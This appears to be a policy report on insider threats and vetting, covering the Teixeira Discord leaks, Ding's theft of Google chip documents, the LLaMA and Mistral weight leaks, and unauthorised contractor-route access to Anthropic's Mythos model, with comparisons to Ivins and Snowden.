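Teixeira began by typing out passages from classified documents. He later posted photographs of printed pages, some with SECRET and TOP SECRET markings. His main audience was an invitation-only Discord server with a few dozen members, many of them teenagers and young men interested in guns and video games. He shared the documents there alongside racist and sexist memes. He also posted to larger groups. Prosecutors said one had at least 150 members, some of whom claimed to live abroad.

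According to the FBI's affidavit, a member of the group said that Teixeira had become afraid that someone at work would see him transcribing documents, so he took them home and photographed them. This made the leak much more dangerous, because a photograph of a stamped page is harder to dismiss than a typed summary from an anonymous gamer, and anyone in the group could repost it in seconds.

The FBI at first dated the start of Teixeira's posts to December 2022, but later evidence showed that they began much earlier. Judge Indira Talwani, who sentenced him, said he had posted "hundreds of documents over a period of a year", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. Many of the documents concerned the war in Ukraine, including troop movements, casualty estimates and weapons deliveries. Others covered the Middle East or revealed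 what the United States had learned by spying on its allies.

On 28 February 2023 another member of the group began reposting the photographs on a different Discord server. They spread to a server for Minecraft players, and by early April they had reached Twitter and pro-Russian Telegram channels. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said he was first briefed on 6 April, more than five weeks after the first repost.

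Investigators found Teixeira about a week after they began looking. On 10 April they interviewed a Discord user who told them that the man behind the posts was called Jack, seemed to live in Massachusetts and had said he was in the Air National Guard. Discord gave them Teixeira's billing details on 12 April. Journalists at the New York Times had been tracing him independently and published his name shortly before his arrest.

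Government computers had also recorded some of what he did. An agency's logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents in February, about a day before its contents appeared elsewhere online. On 6 April, the day the leak became news, he used his work computer to search classified reports for the word "leak". Prosecutors later said that he had opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his work since February 2022. As with the door records at Fort Detrick, nobody seems to have examined this evidence until investigators were looking into a crime.

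### The four incidents

Three members of the unit collectively knew of as many as four occasions on which Teixeira had mishandled or sought out classified material. There was a written record of three of those occasions, according to Benjamin (2023) in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*. Much of the detail comes from three of the unit's memoranda, which prosecutors filed in court in May 2023 when they argued against releasing him on bail.

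The undocumented incident was apparently the earliest. In the summer of 2022, a colleague saw Teixeira reading intelligence on a top secret website, and a supervisor learned of it. Because there was no written record, anyone who dealt with him later could easily have thought his next breach was his first.

On 15 September 2022 a member of the unit saw Teixeira copying from a classified document onto a Post-it note. WBUR reported that a colleague confronted him, but nobody reported him to the security officers or made sure that he shredded the note. According to the unit's memorandum, he was ordered to stop taking notes on classified intelligence in any form. He kept his login, his place on the night shift and his access to the printers.

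The third incident came on 25 October, when Teixeira attended an intelligence briefing and asked very specific questions. A memorandum written two days later noted that he might be ignoring the September instruction. His superiors told him to "cease and desist" from "deep dives" into intelligence and to concentrate on his own job. They also offered to help him explore retraining for an intelligence post, but he declined.

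The order and the offer show that his supervisors saw a keen young airman in the wrong job, and on that view retraining was a sensible suggestion. The wing's policy of inviting technicians to intelligence briefings also made it harder to see his behaviour as a breach. But his refusal should have made his supervisors question their view, since he had turned down a legitimate way to do the work they thought he wanted.

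On 30 January 2023 a master sergeant walking through the operations floor saw Teixeira at a JWICS terminal, viewing intelligence unrelated to his duties. She checked with his supervisors and learned that they had already told him not to seek out such material. A memorandum dated 4 February recorded the incident. This time the appropriate security officials heard about it, but nobody briefed them on the full extent of the earlier violations. To them it looked like a single lapse, although colleagues knew of a pattern that had lasted about six months and continued despite two orders.

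Each time, the unit only told him to stop. Nobody removed his ability to search for or print intelligence, and nothing in the Inspector General's published findings suggests that anyone checked the records of what he had been reading. Checking them in September would have been the most informative step available, because his supervisors had seen only one handwritten note and the logs would have shown months of documents unrelated to his work.

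The Inspector General concluded that if any of the three members had disclosed what they knew, the leaks might have ended "several months" sooner and exposed less. The dates support this, since a suspension after the Post-it note would have ended Teixeira's access almost seven months before his arrest. Even a suspension on 30 January would have prevented a great deal of the damage, because many of the pages that spread worldwide in April were dated late February or early March. It would not have stopped his 2022 posts, the earliest of which probably came before anyone in the unit had noticed anything.

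### Why colleagues held back

Teixeira's supervisors knew about his "intelligence-seeking", meaning that he read and noted down material he did not need. The Inspector General found no evidence that they knew he was disclosing anything, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*. The Inspector General also did not find that anyone in the unit had helped him or wanted secrets to get out.

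The findings were much harsher about how Teixeira's squadron handled what it knew. Some members knew more about his behaviour than the security officials did and understood that they had a duty to report it. They deliberately withheld the details because they feared that the security officials would overreact.

That fear is understandable, though it led them to make a serious mistake. From their point of view, a 20-year-old might have lost his clearance and his career for being too curious if they had made a full report. They saw him regularly and had no reason to think he was a spy, and in the usual sense he wasn't one. A private warning must have seemed proportionate.

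But they were judging him on the small part of his conduct they could see. Whether his curiosity was harmless depended on what he did with the information afterwards, which only someone with access to the logs or his Discord account could have found out. The security officials were better placed to check the logs, but they could not do so in response to incidents nobody had reported to them.

Confusion caused some of the failure. The U.S. Air Force listed inconsistent guidance on reporting security incidents and inconsistent definitions of need to know among the indirect causes. Clearer rules would help an airman who does not know whether a Post-it note must be reported, but they would do much less for one who knows the rule and expects the consequences to be unfair. That airman is more likely to report a colleague if the first response is modest, such as a review of the colleague's searches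 and printing, followed by suspension if the review finds something serious.

The Guard's structure also made discipline harder. Its members normally serve under their state's governor, but the federal government can mobilise them for active duty, and mobilised members come under different disciplinary procedures. Both groups worked together in the wing, and a separate detachment handled administration for the mobilised members. Benjamin lists the difference in disciplinary procedures among the indirect causes of the leak. It may have left supervisors unsure how to punish an airman who ignored an instruction, but it would not have stopped them from telling a security officer.

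A weakness of the Inspector General's account is that the Air Force was investigating itself. It placed the main blame on Teixeira and then on the people around him, which is fair but incomplete. The colonels on Cape Cod did not decide how much of JWICS a technician could search, and even a better-run wing would have given its IT staff logins that opened intelligence from across the government. The investigators did look at organisations outside the unit and criticised the confusion between system access and need to know. But the announced punishments went no higher than colonel, while people well above that rank were responsible for some of the most important decisions about the network.

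### What his vetting found

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him make racial threats and talk about guns at the school and Molotov cocktails. He said he had been discussing a video game. Later that year he applied for the firearms identification card that Massachusetts requires of many gun owners, but the local police refused him because of those remarks.

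Teixeira eventually obtained a firearms identification card. Prosecutors said that in a 2020 application he had cited his position of trust in the US government as a reason to trust him with a gun. This was a weak argument, because the Guard was still deciding whether to give him access to classified information. It also shows how one institution can treat another's approval as evidence that someone is trustworthy, even when neither has learned anything new about the person.

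The people who vetted Teixeira for his clearance knew about the school incident. His lawyers told the court in 2023 that the school had let him return after a psychiatric evaluation, and that the Guard had known about the matter and examined it both before he enlisted and before he received his clearance. The lawyers had an interest in making the episode look settled, but the Inspector General's findings support their main point. Benjamin reports that the background investigation had turned up negative factors about Teixeira and that nobody shared them with his unit.

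Why the adjudicators approved him is less clear. The guidelines tell them to weigh the seriousness and date of a problem, the person's age and maturity at the time, and the likelihood that it will happen again. Teixeira had been 16, had no criminal conviction, and had since enlisted. A rule that permanently excluded anyone with a school suspension would turn away many people who became reliable adults. The remarks were also a warning about violence, and they gave little reason to expect that he would post intelligence reports for his friends.

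The refused licence adds little to this, because the police turned him down over the same remarks that led to his suspension. An investigator who treated the two as separate warnings would have counted one event twice.

A stronger criticism is that the unit received little more than the decision that he was eligible, while the investigators' findings went to the adjudicators. His supervisors therefore did not know that the government had hesitated about their new night-shift technician. The Inspector General counted this among the indirect causes. The drawback of sharing the file more widely is that supervisors might hold a teenager's worst day against him for years. Sharing it might also have made little difference in this case, since the unit already had four incidents of its own to act on. Still, a supervisor who knew about the suspension might have been slower to assume that the Post-it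 note was harmless.

More alarming signs appeared only after he had his clearance. On 30 July 2022 he used his work computer to look up several mass shootings, prosecutors said, and that November he wrote online that he would like to kill large numbers of people. Continuous vetting would not have found the message, because it was in a private chat and had not led to an arrest. But the government could have noticed the searches without looking into his private life, because he made them on a government computer.

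### Punishment

From 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Some lost their posts, and others received non-judicial punishment, which covers lesser penalties that a commander can impose without a trial. The Air Force relieved Colonel Sean Riley of command of the wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led its intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and compliance with policy. The Air Force permanently removed two commanders it had already suspended. It also reassigned the group's intelligence mission to other units.

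In March 2024 Teixeira pleaded guilty to all six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information under the Espionage Act. In return, prosecutors agreed not to bring further charges under that act. ABC's Good Morning America reported that the agreement also required him to answer questions from the Defense and Justice departments and to return any sensitive material he still had. Prosecutors asked for a sentence of 16 years and eight months, and his lawyers for 11 years.

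On 12 November 2024 Talwani sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*). She noted that he had received extensive training in handling classified documents and warnings about the penalties. She also told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

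The Air Force then tried him at a court-martial in March 2025. It had charged him with obstructing justice and with disobeying orders by continuing to seek out intelligence after his superiors told him to stop. Under a plea agreement, he pleaded guilty to obstruction and the Air Force dropped the other charge, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. The court-martial therefore never ruled on whether he had disobeyed the instructions of September and October 2022.

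Teixeira obstructed justice in the weeks before his arrest. He disposed of an iPad, a hard drive and a mobile phone, and told another person to delete his Discord messages, according to the charge quoted by the Utah radio station KVNU. The military judge, Vicki Marcus, sentenced him to a dishonourable discharge with no further prison time. She rejected the prosecution's request for a reprimand and a reduction in rank, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025) reported.

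Teixeira's account of his motive changed. At his sentencing in 2024 he apologised for the harm he had caused. At the court-martial four months later he called himself a "proud patriot" who had exposed President Biden's lies about the war in Ukraine, according to NBC Boston's *Leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty in military court, to be dishonorably discharged* (2025). He also called on President Trump and his administration to reverse his convictions, CBS News reported.

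Teixeira's later explanation, that he wanted to correct what the public believed about the war, is hard to reconcile with what he did. He posted to closed groups of gamers and contacted no journalist, and in 2023 his own lawyers had argued that he never intended the material to spread widely. Showing off to friends fits the evidence better. He may also have sincerely disliked American policy in Ukraine, but that does not explain why he chose that audience.

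### The reforms

The Air Force held a security stand-down within 30 days of the leak, in which its members reviewed procedures and attended training. It later announced changes that match the Inspector General's criticisms fairly closely. These included stricter enforcement of need to know for paper and electronic files, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, and a proper handover of security records when people change assignments. It also promised more guidance on physical security and better training.

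Austin ordered a review of the whole Defense Department, and at the end of June 2023 he signed a memorandum setting out the changes to be made. The department had to assign every cleared person to a security office responsible for them. It would appoint officers to keep track of top secret material, compile a central list of its secure rooms, and plan for equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices in those rooms. Austin also called for a new office to coordinate insider threat work and user monitoring on the department's networks.

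Of these measures, phone detectors would have done little to stop Teixeira, because he carried paper out of the building and photographed it at home. Officers who track top secret documents could have helped if they also tracked printing, but his wing did not track printing at all. Monitoring users would have addressed the problem most directly, since his searches and downloads were by far the strongest evidence against him. Analysts also search widely, so a useful alert would have to take account of a person's job. Fifty searches about Russian artillery would be routine for an analyst who studies it but very odd for someone who maintains cables.

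Enforcing need to know on the network would go further, because it would not depend on anyone noticing a suspicious pattern. The department could give maintenance staff accounts that let them work on the equipment but not read the reports. This is hard to do, because a technician sometimes has to open a page to check that it loads, and every new restriction risks shutting out an analyst who has a good reason to look. The Air Force acknowledged this conflict in its statement on the reforms, where it described balancing protection against the need to get "the right information to the right people at the right time".

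Checking that the department has carried out some of these measures is much easier than checking that they work. An inspector can count the control officers appointed and the airmen trained. To test enforcement of need to know, the inspector would have to log in as a technician and try to open a report on an unrelated subject. To test reporting, the inspector could compare the incidents that supervisors wrote down with those that reached the security office. The audit of the NSA's repairs after Snowden is a reason not to rely on an agency's own count. Continuous vetting was still behind schedule in 2026, and even from a complete version, the 102nd Intelligence Wing would have learned less about Teixeira than three of its members already knew.

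## Leaks and thefts by people whom AI companies had trusted

Trusted insiders have already misused access that AI companies gave them. The known cases involve outside researchers, a customer, an engineer and a contractor. Two of the cases involved model weights. The others involved technical documents and the use of a model that is not known to have left its developer's servers.

### Researchers who applied for LLaMA

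In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers only. It approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and gave them the weights, so they could run the models on their own computers and fine-tune them for any purpose. Meta had no technical means of supervising how they used them.

Early in March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and Meta could not recall them. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them.

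The leaked files were almost certainly genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who had downloaded them, compared them with the official version and told The Verge that they matched. It is much less clear who leaked them. Meta would not discuss the source, and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". People often describe the leaker as an approved researcher, which is the simplest explanation, but Meta has not confirmed it. An approved researcher might also have given the weights to a friend who posted them, or someone might have obtained them by lying on an application.

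Meta's vetting was light. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They wrote that its vetting and safeguards appeared "to have been minimal" and that the full model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The senators were criticising Meta and had not investigated the leak themselves, but the speed of the leak supports their criticism. Checking each applicant's research credentials offers little protection if one careless or defiant person among all those approved can release the model permanently.

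The damage from the LLaMA leak seems to have been small. The senators worried about spam, fraud and malware, but The Verge cited two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had found no documented cases of malicious use of such models. In July 2023 Meta let the public download the next version, Llama 2. However, LLaMA was a weak model by later standards, so the small damage should not much reassure a company whose current model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

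### A customer's employee and the Mistral model

Model weights belonging to the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a Mistral model whose weights the company had not released. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer to whom Mistral had given early access.

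Mensch said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few chosen customers. The copy was compressed, with its numbers stored less precisely to save space, and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help identify a file's origin. He did not name the customer or the employee. He was publicly relaxed about the leak and suggested on Hugging Face that the uploader consider giving Mistral credit.

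The Mistral case is better established than the LLaMA one because the company confirmed both the leak and the leaker's connection to it. The only account of the motive comes from Mensch, who had good commercial reasons to play down the loss. There is no public account of how Mistral vetted the customer. A developer that gives weights to another business usually vets the business, through a contract and perhaps some questions about its security, and the business then decides which of its employees can open the files. Mistral may not have heard of the person who leaked its model until after the leak.

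### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding is the best-documented insider at an AI company, because prosecutors took him to trial. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 after working for two American chip companies. His job was to develop the data centres where the company trains its AI models, which gave him access to internal documents about the design of Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer.

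The Wire China's account of his trial contains no sign that Google vetted him beyond ordinary hiring. Closer vetting in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since he did not begin talking to a recruiter in China until August 2020. On 21 May 2022, he uploaded 129 files to his personal Google account. That month he also spoke for the first time to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which offered him the post of chief technology officer in June. He accepted without telling Google.

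He continued uploading until the spring of 2023. Reported totals range from 500 confidential files to 1,200 documents, partly because prosecutors widened the charges in 2025. The documents ran to more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said about 2,400 of those pages contained trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that runs its training clusters. They did not include the weights of any model.

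#### How Google missed him

Security staff told the court that one of Google's monitoring systems recorded about three trillion data points on employees' activity every day, and another recorded six million uploads and downloads. But Ding had copied text and screenshots into a notes program before exporting them, which removed the labels that the software used to recognise confidential documents.

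In early December 2023 the company noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about other employees, so its security staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China raising money for his own company, but he said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case.

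Fuller had a plausible innocent explanation and a signed promise, much as Snowden's colleague had an answer about software patches. But he could have searched one employee's upload history without reading three trillion data points. About three weeks later, Google's investigators went through the logs of Ding's laptop and found the hundreds of earlier uploads. According to the Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after his conversation with Fuller.

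His absence was another clue that Google missed. Ding had given his badge to an intern and asked her to swipe it now and then so that he would seem to be at the office. She testified that Google employees often did this for one another after the company began requiring them to come in. She did not know that he was pitching a start-up. Google's records should therefore have shown his badge in use in California while his laptop was in China, but nobody compared the two.

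Someone outside Google finally told the company what Ding was doing. In November he had presented his start-up, Zhisuan, at an investor event in Beijing, where one of his slides included an offer to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. The tip arrived one night in late December, and Google suspended his network access within about an hour. It locked his laptop the next morning, but he had already deleted thousands of files from it. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, when he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the following day.

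#### What the courts decided

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

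The dates help to explain this. The charged thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of the evidence tying Ding to the Chinese state dates from late 2023, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed other state bodies as prospective customers and applied to a government programme for recruiting talent. Someone may steal documents to get ahead in business and only later look for a government buyer. Articles from early 2026 that call Ding a convicted spy are out of date.

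On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the sentence exceeded the usual range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". It was still far shorter than the 15 years Teixeira received for giving away military secrets.

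It is uncertain how much the documents helped anyone else. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them, or even opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. But Ding sent a demonstration video to a Chinese start-up programme, where somebody watched it, and prosecutors said the product it showed was really Google's. Ding also knew a lot without the documents. When Rongshu's chairman asked him to brief the staff on Google's internal library, he replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

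### A contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* puts the number of firms at 40, while The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* counts about 40 in addition to a dozen launch partners.

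Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly got in through a computer system that Anthropic provides for outside contractors, partly by using access that one of them had through work for a contractor. Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source familiar with the matter and on documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

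The person told Bloomberg that the group was curious about unreleased models and did not want to do damage with them, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. Its members had avoided questions about hacking and set the model simple tasks such as building websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. The person also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. All of this comes from someone who evidently knew the group well and may have had reasons to make it sound harmless.

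Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had not detected any breach outside that environment or any compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that it was unclear which vendor was involved. It is also unknown what checks the vendor ran on its workers.

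Even if everything in Bloomberg's report is right, the group could use Mythos but did not have its weights. The model would have stayed on servers that Anthropic controls or supervises, where the company can record prompts and close accounts. Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, the group could not have removed the model's safeguards by retraining it, or kept using it after Anthropic shut them out.

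Much of the danger from a model like Mythos, though, comes from people using it. Someone who wanted to break into a hospital's network would need the model only long enough to find a way in, and cutting off the account afterwards would not repair the hospital's computers. Anthropic was therefore lucky that the group apparently had no interest in hacking.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". He is right that wider access makes a leak more likely, but this one reportedly came through a contractor, not through one of the companies Anthropic had chosen for the programme, so Anthropic would have had the same problem with half as many partners.

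Of the people in these cases, the contractor's worker most resembles an outside evaluator who misused their access. Bloomberg reported that the person had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. Tymoteusz, who discussed the report on an online forum, took this to mean "evals", or structured tests of a model's abilities and safety. That may well be right, but companies also use "evaluation" for paying contractors to judge whether a chatbot's answers are polite or correct. Nothing in the published account shows that the person was testing for dangerous capabilities, or had passed the checks a developer might want for someone who was.

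### Has an outside evaluator ever stolen a model?

No public case appears to show a vetted safety evaluator deliberately stealing model weights. The leaker of LLaMA may have been an approved researcher, but nobody has identified that person, and Meta's approval involved little vetting. The Mistral leaker worked for a customer, and Ding was an employee who took documents. The Mythos group reportedly included someone who evaluated models, but there is no evidence that the group obtained the weights.

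This would be more reassuring if thefts usually came to light. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became news because the leakers put the models where anybody could download them. The public found out about Ding because he promoted himself to a room full of investors, and about the Mythos group because somebody who knew the group talked to a reporter. Someone who copied a set of weights to use privately, or to sell to a single buyer, would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

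A company that discovered such a theft might not announce it, because the news could frighten customers and investors and would show other thieves that the company's defences had failed. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding with a signed statement, and the case might have remained a private personnel matter without the tip from outside. Much of what is known about Snowden and Teixeira comes from a congressional committee and an inspector general with the power to demand records. There is no comparable public account of how Meta or Anthropic handled its case.

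Outside evaluators have also had few opportunities to steal model weights. Most work through an interface and would have to break into the developer's systems to get the weights. The absence of thefts by these evaluators is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if developers handed the weights over.

The absence of publicly known thefts is much weaker evidence if most thefts stay secret. Suppose that 200 outside evaluators had held weights and that no theft had become public (both figures are invented). If each evaluator had the same independent chance *p* of stealing them, and every theft became public, the chance of seeing no thefts would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1.5 per cent, so a higher rate would be hard to believe. But if only one theft in ten became public, a rate of up to about 15 per cent, or 30 thieves among the 200, would be compatible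 with the same record. Nobody knows what share of thefts become public, or even how many outsiders have held the weights of an advanced closed model.

None of this is evidence that secret thefts are common. Lindner said that if a random group on Discord could reach Mythos, China had already breached it. He may be right, but the only evidence he offered was the group's success, and the fact that a chat group got in through a contractor's access does not prove that a foreign intelligence service has done the same.

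## What the three cases share, and what vetting can and cannot predict

Ivins never stood trial, so his column in this table describes the case as prosecutors saw it.

| | Ivins | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Anthrax researcher who made and kept the flask RMR-1029 | Systems administrator, then analyst, for NSA contractors | Technician who maintained an intelligence wing's computers and network |
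| Reach of access | The whole flask, often alone and at night | File servers and colleagues' personal drives, later an analyst's documents | Reports from many agencies on a top secret network, and printers |
| Did the job need it? | Yes | He had to move files, but not read them | He had to use the network, but not read the reports |
| Earlier warnings, and who held them | Alarm in July 2000 (clinicians, police); ambiguous medical forms (Army); harassment (a fellow researcher) | Disobedience (CIA); refusal of access in 2010 (CIA, Dell); a suspiciously full drive (a fellow administrator) | School suspension (vetting officials); four incidents (three members of his unit, who told security officials about one) |
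| First known misuse to identification | September 2001 to July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing charges; investigators suspected him by 2004 | July 2012 to June 2013, 11 months | February 2022 to April 2023, 14 months |
| How identified | Genetic tests on the mailed spores, then door records | He named himself | A Discord user's tip and the company's billing records |

Of the three, only Ivins needed the material he had access to for his work. A need-to-know rule would not have kept a vaccine researcher away from spores he had made for his own experiments, though he rarely needed to be alone with them at night. Officials judged Snowden and Teixeira fit to hold secrets, but nobody then decided whether they should read the particular documents they leaked.

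The thefts were also alike in that all three men could take what they wanted without an inventory check showing anything missing.

### Were all three custodians?

The three cases only partly support the idea that organisations should worry most about custodians. That conclusion would follow if all three men had got their material by looking after the store that held it.

Snowden fits the pattern best. His job as an administrator at Dell gave him access to the files and disguised the theft. But his last job was as an analyst at Booz Allen Hamilton, and he could reach some of the documents he took only through that job.

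Ivins kept the flask of spores and recorded withdrawals from it, which mainly made a theft easier to hide. He would have had access to the spores even if a colleague had kept the flask, because he also used them in his work as a scientist.

Teixeira fits the pattern least well. His job maintaining the network gave him a login, but an analyst with the same login could have opened the same reports.

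So custody explains most of Snowden's access, some of Ivins's and little of Teixeira's beyond the login. But all three could work with the material unobserved, and nobody regularly checked what they did with it.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for managers of nuclear sites from cases at nuclear plants, armies, banks and bodyguard units. It cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards, like administrators, are custodians who have access because they protect the site. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff were guards. If four in ten were, guards could account for that share of thefts without being more likely to steal than other employees.

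Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph test. From his case, Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences need especially close review.

### Who held the warnings

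The warnings about Snowden were scattered among the CIA, Dell and a fellow administrator, and the CIA made its entry in the shared database too late for the NSA's check to include it.

Ivins's history was in even more hands, and the people who held parts of it do not appear to have compared them.

In Teixeira's case, by contrast, most of the relevant information apart from the school suspension was already inside one unit, and some of its members had shared what they knew with each other. The failure came afterwards, when people who knew about the earlier incidents chose not to tell the security officials. A better database would have helped with Snowden, but it would not have made Teixeira's supervisors report what they knew.

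Both problems preceded the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. According to Bunn and Sagan, who draw on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and his colleagues at Walter Reed hospital knew he would soon transfer to another base. His formal evaluations were all positive. The Army kept more detailed files locally and destroyed them when an officer moved on.

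Meanwhile, an FBI-led counterterrorism team in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a foreign extremist. The Washington team had jurisdiction and gave the matter a lower priority. Each team thought the other was following his later messages, but neither was. The Washington team checked his evaluations, found only praise and never spoke to his colleagues. As with Teixeira, the people closest to Hasan held back what they knew, and as with Snowden, one office relied on another's records without calling to check.

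### What exposed them

Monitoring did not expose any of the three. The anthrax letters killed people, Snowden named himself, and Teixeira's photographs spread to public channels. In each case the organisation had collected evidence of odd behaviour while the misuse was going on, but nobody appears to have examined it in time.

All three cases became public partly because somebody wanted an audience. Snowden wanted the public to read his files, Teixeira wanted to impress his friends, and whoever posted the anthrax sent it to newsrooms and senators. Spies try to avoid attention, and Hanssen spied on and off for more than twenty years before the FBI caught him in 2001. These three cases are therefore a poor guide to how long a discreet insider can go undetected.

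### Motive, skill and harm

The three men's motives have little in common. Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and Teixeira seems mostly to have been showing off. Prosecutors argued that Ivins feared for his vaccine research and stood to benefit from a scare.

Bunn and Sagan rightly conclude from Ivins's case that screening for disloyalty or for ties to an enemy will miss people who convince themselves that they are doing good. All three men would probably have passed such a screen. Bunn and Sagan accept that Ivins probably sent the letters, but they think he may not have meant to kill or even sicken anyone. They concede that his errors of judgment were extreme enough to come close to malice, but argue that the death toll would have been much larger if he had meant harm. This argument is weak because it assumes that he could predict what the powder would do in the post,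 and anyone who mails live anthrax has at least accepted that people may die.

Grievance is not common to all three cases either. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 92 per cent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. Snowden's quarrel over the software patch, about three weeks before his first known downloads, fits that pattern. No similar setback is known in Teixeira's case, and his superiors had offered to help him retrain for the work he seemed to want.

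The skills they needed also differed greatly. Whoever made the anthrax powder had to grow, purify and dry spores, though experts disagree about how much training that takes. Snowden used common programs and a short script. Teixeira needed a printer and a phone, yet he went on longer than Snowden, partly because Snowden chose when to stop.

Five people died in the anthrax attacks. Nobody has publicly tied a death to Snowden's disclosures, and outsiders cannot judge the military damage because officials blacked out the details. His first disclosure led to a change in the law. Teixeira exposed what the United States knew about a war in progress, with no comparable public benefit.

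A profile broad enough to fit a middle-aged scientist in psychiatric care, a 29-year-old administrator and a 21-year-old airman would also fit much of the trusted workforce.

### Why three failures give no failure rate

Ivins, Snowden and Teixeira are famous because vetting failed to stop them. Cases chosen this way will all be failures of vetting, so they cannot be used to estimate how often vetting fails.

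Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people the system trusted. The latest public government-wide count appears to be in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which lists 4,243,937 people as eligible for classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access at the time, and the rest were eligible in case they needed it. About 1.38 million of the total were eligible for top secret material.

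These totals are only a rough denominator. They should not include Ivins for 2001, because working with anthrax did not require a clearance then. They also cover a single day, while people join and leave every year.

The numerator is harder to establish. In August 2024, the Biometric Update article *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems* reported that ten people with top secret clearances had been arrested for or convicted of espionage since 2023. Dividing ten by 1.38 million gives about one in 138,000. That is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it covers less than two years and counts only people who were caught.

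Vetting may also prevent leaks that nobody counts. Someone who intends to sell secrets may never apply, because applicants have to answer questions about debts and foreign contacts and may have to take a polygraph. Others apply and are rejected. Nobody records either group as prevented leaks, because they never had access to secrets. ODNI's report charts how often the intelligence agencies denied or revoked clearances, but officials blacked out the percentages. Even those figures would not show how many of the rejected applicants would have done harm, and some would surely have been loyal.

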